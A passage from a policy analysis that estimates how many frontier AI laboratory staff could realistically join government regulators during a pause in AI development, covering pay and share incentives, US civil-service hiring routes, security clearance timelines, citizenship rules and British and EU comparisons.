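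**The laboratory lays the researcher off.** The researcher has lost the salary and unvested shares either way, so a government job competes only with the best other offer. If only one company paused, a rival might match the old pay, and the researcher would be no easier to recruit than before. In an international pause, thousands of people with similar skills might be looking for work at once. If the best private offer fell below $197,200 a year, the government job would pay more.

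**If the laboratory grants leave,** the researcher's shares vest whether or not they take the government job, so the choice depends on the gap in cash salary. Government pay matters much more in this case. A government salary of $292,300 would cut the threshold by about a third, to $0.4 million. Conflict-of-interest rules determine whether a regulator's employee could keep the shares.

Sanders and Schneier cite research that gives a rough idea of how large W might be. It found that industrial research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20% below those of similar jobs that forbid it. The example researcher receives $1.5 million a year in cash and shares, so a 20% discount would be $0.3 million a year, or $0.6 million over two years. That is about what the leave case requires and less than a quarter of what is needed if the laboratory keeps paying. But it's unclear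 whether people on seven-figure packages would give up the same proportion, and a regulator may have to keep much of its work secret.

Working for the regulator could help or hurt a researcher's later career. Researchers' skills normally go stale after two years away from a laboratory, but a pause would slow that loss because nobody else would be training stronger models either. Auditors and laboratories would also value knowledge of how the regulator works. But some managers might hesitate to rehire someone who had spent the pause inspecting them.

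The model also suggests that people would wait before leaving their laboratories. If a researcher values W and C together at $1 million, which is a lot, and has a best other offer of $400,000 a year, they should move only if their chance of staying at the laboratory for two years is below about 27%. If they value W and C together at $0.5 million, the chance would have to be below 4%. Waiting is even more attractive in reality, since someone who stays can resign later. Regulators would therefore get few applicants early in a pause, when they needed inspectors most, unless laboratories had already announced layoffs or offered leave.

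### What the share listing changes

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock that day and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*. At least 400 early hires hold shares worth $100 million or more.

Employees who leave keep the shares they already own. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) noted that current and former employees were among the holders of the 315 million shares that became eligible for sale on the first day. An early employee could resign, take a government job and sell on the same timetable as former colleagues. Owning the shares while regulating the company would be a conflict of interest, but selling them would remove much of it.

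The listing changes how much the dollar amounts in the inequality matter, though not the amounts themselves. A researcher with $1 million in savings who turns down $2.6 million gives up the chance to more than triple their wealth. For one who has sold $20 million of shares, the same sum is 13% of what they already have. Such people can afford to work for a government, and a salary of $292,300 would probably attract them no more than $197,200 would. But the listing also lets them retire, fund a start-up or do research on their own instead.

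Recent hires, by contrast, hold mostly unvested stock, which now has a public price. At the $83 listing price, the unvested RSUs total about $85 billion. *Fortune* reported that by 4 December the shares stood about 45% above that price, which would raise the example researcher's loss from $2 million to $2.9 million. A pause that sank the share price would reduce that loss.

On the day of the listing, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that newly rich staff would leave. Some evidence from before the listing suggests that few of those leaving would go to a regulator. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had already cashed out $14 billion of shares by June 2026, yet there was no visible rush into public service. Google DeepMind's researchers receive Alphabet shares, which they can sell on the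 open market, but most of those who leave join rival laboratories.

Wealth may not make people feel secure either. A financial adviser told Axios that engineers with a lot of stock very often ask what would happen if their good fortune ended.

### The staff letter

The July letter is the most visible sign that laboratory staff worry about the speed of AI development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the number of signers on 28 July, and the website of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) now lists 1,171. That is less than a tenth of the staff of the companies involved.

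The signatures are weak evidence that anyone would move to a regulator. The signers wanted the government to back tools for slowing AI, but did not offer to join the government and build them. Signing required no sacrifice and probably carried little risk, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several chief scientists signed too. A person can also sign in the hope that a slowdown will make their current job safer to do, which is a reason to stay in it.

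The published comments also support this. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a start-up laboratory, wrote that he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Another signer, Christian Ryan of Anthropic, wrote as a foreign national, and citizenship rules might keep foreign nationals out of an American agency.

The letter is still useful as a list of people to call. A CAISI recruiter could start with the staff who commented on evaluations and misuse, and ask whether they would come for a year. A better test of willingness would be a survey asking staff whether they would accept a job with a stated salary, location and length of service.

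### Resignations over safety

Resigning is stronger evidence of motive than signing a statement, because it takes a greater sacrifice. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 over safety, and David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October. On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

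People who followed this advice would have shown they could give up unvested shares for a cause, and so have a high W. But they can serve that cause in many ways outside government. On the day Anthropic listed, Coxon spoke at a protest outside its headquarters, where more than 100 people demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. Bengio himself founded LawZero, a nonprofit that does safety research and would want to hire some of the same people. Campaigns and nonprofits can usually hire someone within weeks and let them speak freely, while civil servants have to be careful what they say in public.

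Some staff with the same worries think they can do more by staying. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) described elite researchers who push executives towards stronger safety measures and government oversight, and who have considerable freedom to criticise their employers in public. They would lose their influence over the company by leaving, which makes W smaller. This influence probably depends on how badly the company needs them, so a long pause could weaken it and make a job at a regulator more attractive.

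Anthropic also tries to hire people who would stay without the money. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. Staff who really would stay are probably the most likely to accept a government salary, but many of them joined because they believed a careful laboratory was the best place to make AI safe. A regulator would have to persuade them that a pause had changed that.

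### People who have moved

Even without a pause in AI development, a few well-known researchers have moved from laboratories to governments, most of them to UK AISI. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind and became the institute's chief scientist. Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, became its chief technology officer. Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford professor who had also worked at DeepMind, became a research director. Tomek Korbak went from Anthropic to the institute and later to OpenAI.

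Paul Christiano, the best-known American recruit, led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, left in 2021 to found a research nonprofit, and joined the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, as head of AI safety in 2024.

All of them had interesting work elsewhere when they moved, so W and C were evidently enough to outweigh the pay cut. Most got senior posts where they could shape a new organisation, and a regulator can offer only a few of those. An ordinary engineer who joined as the sixtieth member of a testing team would have much less influence. Most of the moves also happened in 2023 and 2024, before laboratory shares reached their present value.

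A pause could make the ordinary posts more appealing. The people who checked that laboratories had stopped training would do work that nobody could do from inside a company, and the safety of the pause might depend on them. This seems the best reason to expect W to rise during a pause, at least among staff who support it. Staff who think the pause is a mistake may not want to enforce it at any salary.

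### An experiment with public-sector wages

The best evidence on how pay affects recruitment to government comes from Mexico. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) studies a 2011 programme that hired community development agents to work in some of the country's poorest municipalities. The researchers randomly assigned the programme's 106 recruitment sites to advertise a monthly wage of either 5,000 pesos, about $400 at the time, or 3,750 pesos. They then compared the two groups of applicants on tests of intelligence, personality and motivation for public service.

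The higher wage attracted applicants who scored higher on the intelligence test and had earned more in their previous jobs, and the researchers found no sign that they cared less about public service. About 58% of successful applicants accepted the job at the higher wage, compared with about 43% at the lower one. Taking applications and acceptances together, the researchers estimated that a 1% rise in the wage would increase the number of people a government could recruit by about 2%. People were less willing to work in distant or badly off municipalities, but higher pay partly made up for this.

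If that estimate held for a regulator, raising the top salary by 48%, from $197,200 to $292,300, would roughly double the number of recruits. But the applicants in Mexico were in a very different position from laboratory staff. Both Mexican wages were roughly in line with what applicants could earn elsewhere, so an extra 1,250 pesos could easily change their decision. For a researcher whom the laboratory still pays, an extra $95,000 a year closes less than a tenth of the gap. The estimate is more plausible for people who have lost their jobs or are on leave, because their alternatives are closer to government pay.

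The finding on motivation probably carries over better. Officials sometimes fear that high salaries will attract people who care only about money, and there is some evidence for this. *Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) found that advertising higher pay for a new village health job in Uganda discouraged the most socially minded applicants, because they took it as a sign that the job was about earning money. But a laboratory researcher who accepts $292,300 is usually taking a large pay cut, so applicants would be unlikely to see a job at a regulator as a way to get rich.

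### How many would accept

The evidence on how many staff would move is thin. Perhaps 2% to 5% of those who leave a laboratory by choice would accept a government job at current government salaries, since most would go to rivals, start-ups or nonprofits. Among those who are laid off, or who leave because their shares have collapsed in value, 10% to 20% seems reasonable if the pause covers at least the whole country.

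In a six-month pause, 140 to 350 people might leave, nearly all by choice. Between 3 and 18 of them would be willing to take a government job. Over two years, 700 to 2,300 might leave. If ordinary departures account for a fifth of all idled staff, as assumed earlier, and layoffs and falling share prices for the rest, about 25 to 250 people would be willing to take a government job.

Leave with continued vesting could matter more than any pay rise, because it would also reach people who never intended to resign. If 5% of idled staff took it, 140 to 350 people could start within months of the pause, rather than after a year or two of falling share prices.

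## Civil-service hiring rules and how long they take

An engineer who accepts a government salary can start work only after an agency has funded a post and completed the hiring process. In the United States, that process takes about a hundred days on average. Each of the quicker routes excludes some laboratory staff or some of the work a regulator would want them to do.

### From vacancy to first day

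An engineer who leaves a job testing models for hacking skills at Anthropic during a pause, and wants to do the same work for a federal agency, cannot apply until the agency approves the vacancy. An executive order of October 2025 requires each agency to have a committee that approves every vacancy, and to write a yearly staffing plan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025). President Trump had frozen most civilian hiring in January 2025, with an exception for national security, and then ordered a plan to limit agencies to one hire for every four people who left. In the year to January 2026, about 122,000 people joined the federal workforce and 386,826 left, according to Fortune (2026).

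Newhouse (2026), in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*, reported that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had told agencies to build their staffing plans around technology recruits. But the same guidance set a goal that at least 33% of outside hires be early-career workers, and an experienced laboratory engineer wouldn't count towards it.

The agency next analyses the job, listing its tasks and the skills they require. It can reuse an old analysis for a post it fills often, but inspecting laboratories during a pause would be new work, so it would need a new analysis. The agency then advertises the post on USAJOBS, the government's recruitment website. The 2025 rules add four essay questions to most announcements, including one on how the applicant would advance the president's executive orders.

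When applications close, human resources staff check that each applicant is eligible and qualified. They rank the qualified applicants using at least one technical test, apply the legal preference for veterans, and send the best names to the hiring manager, who interviews them. The use of technical tests is fairly new. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) found that 90% of open competitions relied only on a self-rating questionnaire and a résumé review by human resources staff. A technical test should favour someone from a laboratory, but somebody has to write and mark it, and the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, concluded in its November 2025 report *Building AI Surge Capacity* that hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to judge AI specialists.

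According to the Federation's figures, an agency takes 55 days on average to get from a hiring request to an accepted offer, and the recruit starts 46 days later. Background checks take up some of those 46 days, and a post that needs a security clearance can take much longer. While an engineer waits to start, an auditing firm or a nonprofit could make them a rival offer and have them working the following week.

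The average time to hire a federal employee has changed little in recent years. FEDmanager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines* reported an average of 101.2 days in fiscal year 2023, four days longer than in 2021. OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026) reported 101 days for 2024 and set a target of 80. Hiring specialists doesn't seem to be any faster. GAO OIG, the inspector general of Congress's audit office, found that GAO took about 103 days to fill its most important kinds of post, including information technology managers.

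At that speed, a 90-day pause would end before the average recruit started. In a six-month pause, an agency that requested a new employee on the first day would have that person at work for about the last 80 days. Any training would take up some of those days.

### Quicker routes and whom they exclude

The Institute for Law & AI looked for ways to bring outside specialists into government during a crisis. It identified three hiring authorities as the most promising and discussed a fourth, direct hire, in an appendix.

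The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency borrow someone from a university, a nonprofit or a federally funded research centre for two years, with one possible extension of two more. The lender can keep paying the person's salary, so the agency may get a specialist without paying one. For-profit companies cannot lend staff under the Act, even if they are public benefit corporations like Anthropic. The institute thought that OpenAI might qualify through its nonprofit arm, depending on which part of the organisation employed the person. A researcher who left a laboratory for a nonprofit such as METR, which evaluates AI models, would have to work there for at least 90 days before METR could lend them to an agency.

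Agencies can appoint people from any employer as experts or consultants. An agency can pay an expert no more than the top basic rate of the General Schedule, about $163,000 in 2025, without the supplement for expensive cities. An expert may also waive government pay and keep a company salary, which would suit someone on paid leave if the conflict-of-interest rules allowed it.

Regulations forbid an agency to use experts for work its regular employees do, or to cover staff shortages. CAISI's regular employees test models, so a laboratory engineer hired as an expert could probably advise on a new kind of test but not join the team that runs the existing ones. A pause would create a staff shortage that CAISI could not fill by hiring experts.

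Schedule A is a group of exceptions to competitive hiring, and agencies can use most of them to hire people from private companies. Agencies pay these recruits on the General Schedule and cannot share the cost with an employer. The exception for a "critical hiring need" allows 30-day appointments with one 30-day extension. That is long enough to help verify a 45-day halt, but only someone on leave would take such a job. Another exception covers fellowships and exchanges with industry and allows appointments of up to four years, which makes it the best fit for idled staff. OPM could also create a new exception for a pause without asking Congress.

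Under direct-hire authority, an agency still has to advertise the post but can skip rating and ranking applicants. OPM has approved it across the government for some AI jobs, and it can lead to a permanent career. The drawback for laboratory staff is that agencies must give priority to qualified federal employees who were laid off. There are probably few such people with AI skills, since most federal departures were resignations and retirements, and Fortune counted only about 17,000 formal layoffs.

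| Route | Whom it can reach | Main obstacle for idled staff | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and research centres | For-profit companies cannot take part | 3 to 6 months, sometimes a year |
| Expert or consultant | Anyone | No work that regular employees do | Potentially short, but internal reviews can delay it |
| Schedule A | Mostly anyone | General Schedule pay, and short limits on some versions | Weeks to months, commonly 3 to 6 months |
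| Direct hire | Anyone who answers the advertisement | Priority for laid-off federal employees | Days in rare cases, before clearance, but often slower than Schedule A |

At three to six months, these routes are no faster than the 101-day average for ordinary hiring. The comparison is inexact because the average includes many routine jobs, while the specialists the institute had in mind often need special agreements or legal reviews. Still, an agency that started recruiting only when a pause began would probably save little time by using one of these routes.

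The government could save much more time by starting earlier. The institute recommends a reserve corps of specialists whom agencies recruit and clear in advance, then call up when needed. Some of the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" might join one, since they could keep their laboratory jobs until a pause began. But a similar corps, the National Defense Executive Reserve, had few members and little money, and the government never activated it. It was a Cold War pool of volunteers drawn largely from industry. A laboratory might also refuse to release its reservists during a pause, since the institute warned that lending organisations might do this in a crisis.

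An agency can also hire engineers through a contractor. In cases of "unusual and compelling urgency" it can skip the usual open competition for the contract, which may be quicker than hiring staff. But contractors may not direct federal employees, and the agency needs staff who know enough to check the contractor's work, so CAISSI would need some engineers of its own before it could make much use of contracted ones.

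### Tech Force's first year

Tech Force is the best recent measure of how quickly the US government can hire technologists when it tries. At the launch in December 2025, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said the 1,000 recruits might be in place as soon as the end of March 2026. OPM advertises centrally, then tests and screens applicants. Agencies choose from its lists, and the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* pointed out that agencies must also fund the positions. Recruits join under the Schedule A exception for fellowships, normally for two years. OPM's *Mission Engineer*, a vacancy for weapons analysts at the Pentagon that closes on 22 December 2026, offers $143,913 to $187,093 and a possible extension to four years.

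By late May, agencies had hired 180 to 200 people through Tech Force, but only 10 had started work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year*. About 60 had started by June, six months after the launch, or roughly 6% of the programme's target. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reported about 500 at work in mid-November, half the target after eleven months. The programme therefore added close to 90 people a month after June.

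Officials gave several reasons for the slow start:

- Kupor said that human resources staff in the agencies were confused about which rules applied. The priority for laid-off employees, for example, does not apply to Tech Force.
- Agencies were not used to hiring from a central list.
- The chief information officer of the housing department said that agencies' personnel offices were busy with other priorities.
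- Dawn Zimmer, the chief information officer of the Department of Energy, said that bringing people on board took a long time even after an agency had found them.
- Pete Waterman, who directs a government programme for approving cloud services, blamed the preference for veterans. His agency temporarily put him on leave after he wrote this on LinkedIn.

Most of these problems concern the hiring procedure rather than a shortage of willing applicants. Agencies pay Tech Force recruits, including some recent graduates, at the GS-14 level, which is good pay for many of them. The programme is therefore a fairly good measure of how long hiring takes when pay is not the main obstacle.

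This evidence is much less informative about experienced laboratory staff. The engineering managers are the closest match, because they come from about 40 partner companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's public-sector business, and take leave to serve. In May only three or four were in the process of joining, although the Justice Department had agreed in March that they could keep their deferred pay. Nobody had paused AI development, so the companies still had plenty of work for these managers and little reason to encourage them to go. Many more might join during a pause.

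Another reason Tech Force is an imperfect test of a regulator's hiring is that its recruits mostly modernise government computer systems or help agencies adopt AI. OPM did not list frontier model evaluation among the project types at the launch, though the Institute for Law & AI thought adding it would attract stronger applicants. A regulator that needed 50 people would also have an easier task than a programme that needed 1,000 across many agencies, provided the regulator's personnel office was ready.

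The programme could shorten the wait in a future pause. It has already produced special recruiting tracks, such as NASA Force and the Pentagon's War Force (Graham, June 2026, *Pentagon launches 'War Force' initiative to onboard tech talent*), and OPM could create a similar one for a body that oversees AI laboratories. The screening tests already exist and participating agencies know the rules, so the new track should place its first ten people in less than the five months the programme took. Agencies might still not hire everyone OPM selected. In the last ten years of the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which also relied on central selection, an average of half the finalists never got a federal job.

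### Posts and money at CAISSI

CAISI had no vacancies to fill through any of these hiring routes in the autumn of 2026. On 19 November, NIST's careers page for the unit still listed all six teams as not hiring. The only opening it mentioned was a research associateship on the applied systems team, run through the National Academies, with application rounds in February and August.

Money is probably a large part of the reason. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At the top General Schedule salary, $10 million would pay about 50 people and leave nothing for benefits, computing or the existing staff. If 50 laboratory engineers applied on the first day of a pause, CAISSI could not hire them without a new appropriation or a transfer from elsewhere in the Commerce Department.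 The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would solve this by providing $100 million a year, but Congress has not passed it.

The unit also lacks settled leadership. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months, so the head of NIST is now also its acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Someone has to ask for new posts, defend them before the hiring committee and interview the candidates, which is hard for senior staff who are leaving or changing offices. Some people argue, however, that the move could bring CAISSI more money by linking it more closely to the president. If it did, CAISSI could use the months before a pause to write the job descriptions and tests,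 which cost little and would shorten later hiring by weeks.

### Britain and the European Union

The British civil service normally has to recruit through open competition, but it can make temporary appointments and accept secondments for up to two years without one. Secondees can come from private firms, so Google DeepMind could lend an evaluator to UK AISI, an arrangement that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act rules out for American laboratories. The institute has also advertised technical posts on fixed-term contracts of around two years, which would suit someone who expected to return to a laboratory.

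There seems to be no published average hiring time for UK AISI, but its early history suggests that it can hire quickly. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government set up in 2023 with £100 million. When Ian Hogarth became the taskforce's chair that June, the ministry employed one full-time researcher with frontier AI experience. In the taskforce's eleventh week, Hogarth reported a team with a combined 50 years of such experience. A combined total can make a small team sound larger, but eleven weeks is less time than an average American civil-service vacancy takes to fill. The taskforce had money and the prime minister's support from the start, while CAISI has had trouble getting either.

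The EU AI Office hires more slowly. Competitions for permanent officials often take more than a year, and temporary contracts for specialists can last at most six years. Applications for its first large call for specialists closed in late March 2024, and the Commission planned for people to start that autumn, about six months later. The Commission can also borrow outside experts, but they normally have to come from public bodies, universities or nonprofit research organisations, much as in the American scheme. An engineer at Mistral AI or at DeepMind's Paris office would therefore have to resign and apply for a contract. If the pause lasted six months, the engineer would probably start at about the time training resumed.

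## Citizenship, security clearance and the number who could start in time

Most American recruits begin work after a short preliminary check. A recruit who needs to see classified material has to wait for a security clearance, which can take longer than the hiring itself. People who are not US citizens cannot join CAISSI.

### Which posts need a clearance

Work on a model's most dangerous abilities is the most likely to need a clearance. When CAISI advertised for specialists to judge how well AI models can hack, it accepted only people who already held a Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information (TS/SCI), which is intelligence that agencies keep under extra controls. The recruits would compare models' abilities with the methods of real attackers and brief national security officials. The few laboratory staff who could apply probably used to work for the military,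 an intelligence agency or a defence contractor.

CAISI listed no security clearance requirement for a research scientist who would study how AI performs in businesses and federal agencies. The recruit had to pass a drug test and disclose their finances.

Testing for weapons-related abilities may or may not require a security clearance. An engineer can measure how well a model answers biology questions without access to classified information. Judging whether the answers would help someone build a weapon may mean comparing them with what the government knows about weapons programmes, much of which is classified. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026), allow testing in classified environments and let evaluators from other agencies take part. According to NIST, more than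 ten agencies had joined CAISI's national security testing group, the TRAINS Taskforce, by May. During a pause, new recruits could therefore build and run the tests while officials with clearances interpreted the results.

Checking that a laboratory had stopped training should need fewer clearances, because the evidence would be company secrets rather than state secrets. Inspectors would read records of computing jobs, compare them with the company's chips and electricity use, and interview staff. An international pause would be an exception, because evidence about foreign data centres might come from intelligence agencies.

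### How an American clearance works

Nobody can apply for a clearance independently. An agency, or a contractor with classified work, has to sponsor the person, normally after making a conditional job offer. The process then has up to four steps:

1. The recruit fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use.
2. Investigators check criminal, credit and other records. For a Top Secret clearance they also interview people such as former colleagues and neighbours. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of these investigations.
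3. Adjudicators, the officials who make the decision, weigh the findings against national guidelines.
4. For SCI, the recruit needs a further review and approval. Some intelligence agencies also require a polygraph test or a psychological examination, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*.

The newest DCSA figures cover contractors' employees. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported that a first Top Secret clearance took 243 days on average in the spring of 2026: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. A Secret clearance took 197 days, including 117 for adjudication.

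Government-wide figures are lower. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, gives averages of 148 days for "high risk" cases, which include Top Secret, and 85 days for "moderate risk" cases, which include Secret. But these averages cover only the fastest 90% of cases in the previous quarter, and the averages for all cases could be much higher.

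| Measure | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors' staff, all cases, April to June 2026 | 197 days | 243 days |
| Whole government, fastest 90%, January to March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days |
| Government target | 40 days | 75 days |
| Institute for Law & AI estimate, 2025 | several months | with SCI, at least 6 months and often a year or more |
| Intelligence agencies' own average | not given | 9 to 12 months for the whole process |

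The official numbers roughly agree with the institute's estimates, given that they leave out the extra approval for SCI. They still call for some caution, because GAO, Congress's audit office, has found the data on clearance times too unreliable for proper oversight. Clearance times have also improved only recently. GAO found that the time for a first Top Secret clearance lengthened from 2022 to 2025, while the council's figure for high-risk cases fell from 220 days in the summer of 2025 to 148 by early 2026.

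AI might shorten the wait further. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, June 2026) quotes a DCSA official who described using AI for many tiny decisions and then passing the results to a person. The average times for that quarter do not yet show such a large drop. To help much, automation would also have to cover adjudication, which is now the longest step for contractors' staff. The government already automates adjudication of the simpler cases, and 39 of the 68 agencies it wants to include use the service.

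### Starting before the clearance arrives

About 80% of the workers whom agencies vet can start after a preliminary determination, before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only about half of agencies supplied data. The preliminary determination took an average of 24 days for high-risk posts and 11 for moderate-risk ones. It lets an engineer begin work but doesn't by itself give access to classified files.

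An interim clearance gives provisional access, and officials can grant it 5 to 10 days after receiving a properly completed SF-86, according to ClearanceJobs' *What is an interim security clearance?*. Experts told the Institute for Law & AI that interim clearances can save several months, but that agencies differ in how often they grant them, and some agencies restrict holders so tightly that they can do little useful work.

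Staff who already hold a clearance should be able to move quickly. One part of the Department of War (the Pentagon) takes up to two days to accept a clearance from another. But the institute found that this can take weeks or months between departments, sometimes because agencies interpret the same standards differently. An intelligence agency may repeat its whole clearance process.

Some Californian applicants worry about past drug use, since marijuana is legal under state law. Guidance from 2021, which the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals quoted in a clearance case, treats past recreational use as relevant but not decisive. The institute's experts said that agencies apply it unevenly, with some tolerating almost no past use and others overlooking use from several years ago. Current use is a much bigger obstacle. The federal government loosened its classification of medical marijuana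 in 2026, but *Any Re-Leaf for Security Clearance Holders and Applicants* (2026), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that applicants still may not use it. CAISI's advertisements show that a post without a clearance can also require a drug test.

### Vetting in Britain

UK AISI requires much less of most recruits. In its advertisement *Misuse Red Team*, for researchers who try to break models' safeguards, the institute asked for a criminal record check and the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, the ordinary check for government staff. It strongly preferred people who could also pass a Counter Terrorist Check (CTC). Roles that need higher clearance are exceptions. The higher levels are Security Check (SC), roughly comparable to an American Secret clearance, and Developed Vetting (DV), closer to Top Secret.

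Ministers do not publish current times for any of these clearances. They told Parliament in April 2026 that UK Security Vetting, the government's vetting service, was meeting its targets at every level (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2026). The last detailed targets, given in *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* by the NAO, Britain's public spending auditor, were to finish 85% of CTC and SC cases within 25 days and 85% of DV cases within 95. The service reviews its targets regularly, so they may have changed. If they haven't, a CTC usually takes less than a month.

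A sudden rise in applications could slow vetting down. The vetting service finished only 7% of DV cases on time in April 2022, and only 15% of CTC and SC cases that September. Fifty recruits for UK AISI would add little to the national caseload, but their cases would join the same queue as everyone else's.

For people who move to Britain for the job, the residence requirement is a bigger problem than the time vetting takes. According to UK AISI's *Careers*, CTC and SC usually require at least two recent years in the country, and DV at least ten. Google DeepMind's established London staff would mostly meet the two-year rule. A researcher who moved from San Francisco at the start of a pause would not, and could take only a post that needed none of these clearances.

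### Citizenship

American citizenship rules exclude more people than clearance rules do, because they apply even to unclassified work. NIST requires US citizenship for every job at CAISSI. Foreign nationals cannot hold a US clearance, though the Institute for Law & AI notes that agencies can sometimes give them limited access to classified information. Naturalised citizens are eligible for both CAISSI jobs and clearances, but relatives and contacts abroad can lengthen the clearance investigation.

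The laboratories do not seem to publish how many of their researchers are foreign nationals. The best substitute is the National Science Foundation's survey of new doctorates, in which people on temporary visas have earned about 60% of US computer science doctorates in recent years. That probably overstates the foreign share at a laboratory, because some of these graduates leave the country, others eventually become citizens, and many laboratory engineers have no doctorate. MacroPolo, a research group, found that in 2022 only 37% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in the United States, although a foreign first degree doesn't prove foreign citizenship. It seems reasonable to guess that 40% to 60% of the laboratories' researchers are US citizens.

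Layoffs would make this worse for American regulators. A foreign worker on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave the country. A private audit firm can sponsor that worker, but CAISI can't.

UK AISI could benefit because it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, though non-technical posts follow the stricter civil-service rules. But its careers page listed no technical vacancies in the autumn of 2026. The EU AI Office normally requires staff to be citizens of an EU country, and exceptions need special approval. Since Brexit, that rules out most British employees of Google DeepMind. An Indian researcher in London could join the British regulator but neither of the other two.

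### A calendar for three lengths of pause

If CAISSI had an approved, funded post on the first day of a pause and a suitable engineer applied at once, the engineer would accept an offer on day 55 and start on day 101, assuming the average speed of federal hiring.

If the steps run in sequence, the agency starts the clearance on day 101. If they run in parallel, the recruit submits the SF-86 on day 55. The table shows how many days of the pause would remain once the engineer could do the full job, with the parallel figure first.

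| Clearance needed | 6-month pause | 12-month pause | 24-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 days | 264 days | 629 days |
| Secret, 85 days | 42 / 0 | 225 / 179 | 590 / 544 |
| Top Secret, 148 days | 0 / 0 | 162 / 116 | 527 / 481 |
| Top Secret, 243 days | 0 / 0 | 67 / 21 | 432 / 386 |
| Top Secret with SCI, one year | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 310 / 264 |

In a six-month pause, nobody without an existing clearance could do Top Secret work before training restarted. Running the steps in parallel saves 46 days, which makes a difference in a one-year pause but isn't enough in a six-month one. An interim clearance could allow some classified work from about day 101, if the agency grants one and doesn't restrict it too much.

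The table assumes that the engineer applies on the first day, but the earlier pay comparison suggests that most people would wait to see whether their laboratory kept them on, which would leave them less time. Someone who resigned three months into a one-year pause would have no time left for a Top Secret post at the slower clearance speed. However, the table leaves out the unclassified work, such as writing tests, that recruits can do while they wait.

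The reserve corps mentioned earlier would avoid most of these delays, because its members would have their clearances before a pause began.

### How many people would start work

The example below puts numbers into the formula from the opening section for one employer, CAISI. It is an illustration, not a forecast. It leaves out conflict-of-interest rules and assumes that Congress has funded the posts.

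| Factor | 6 months, low | 6 months, high | 24 months, low | 24 months, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idled staff | 2,800 | 6,900 | 2,800 | 6,900 |
| Share released | 5% | 5% | 25% | 33% |
| Share willing | 2% | 5% | 3.6% | 11% |
| Share eligible | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Share hired and cleared in time | 12% | 22% | 18% | 43% |
| **People who start work** | **0** | **2** | **2** | **65** |

The rows for idled staff, release and willingness use the earlier estimates, and the eligibility row uses the guess about citizenship above. The 24-month figures for willingness include both people who leave by choice and those who lose their jobs or whose company shares collapse in value.

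The share hired and cleared in time is the product of two figures. The first is the half of willing and eligible people who get a post, based on the rate for finalists in the Presidential Management Fellows programme. The second is the share who leave their laboratories early enough to start before the pause ends, assuming departures are spread evenly throughout it. In the high cases no post needs a clearance, so anyone who leaves at least 101 days before the end can start. That is 86% of leavers over 24 months, and halving it gives 43%. In the low 24-month case every post needs a Top Secret clearance with SCI, which begins only after hiring is complete, so only the 36% who leave in the first 264 days can start in time. The low six-month case assumes a Secret clearance processed alongside hiring, because requiring Top Secret would reduce the result to zero.

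Over 24 months, willingness makes the most difference. Moving it from its low to its high value triples the result. The same change in either the number of idled staff or the share hired and cleared in time multiplies the result by about 2.4, compared with 1.5 for citizenship and 1.3 for release. In a six-month pause, clearance can matter more than any of these, because requiring Top Secret excludes everyone who doesn't already have it.

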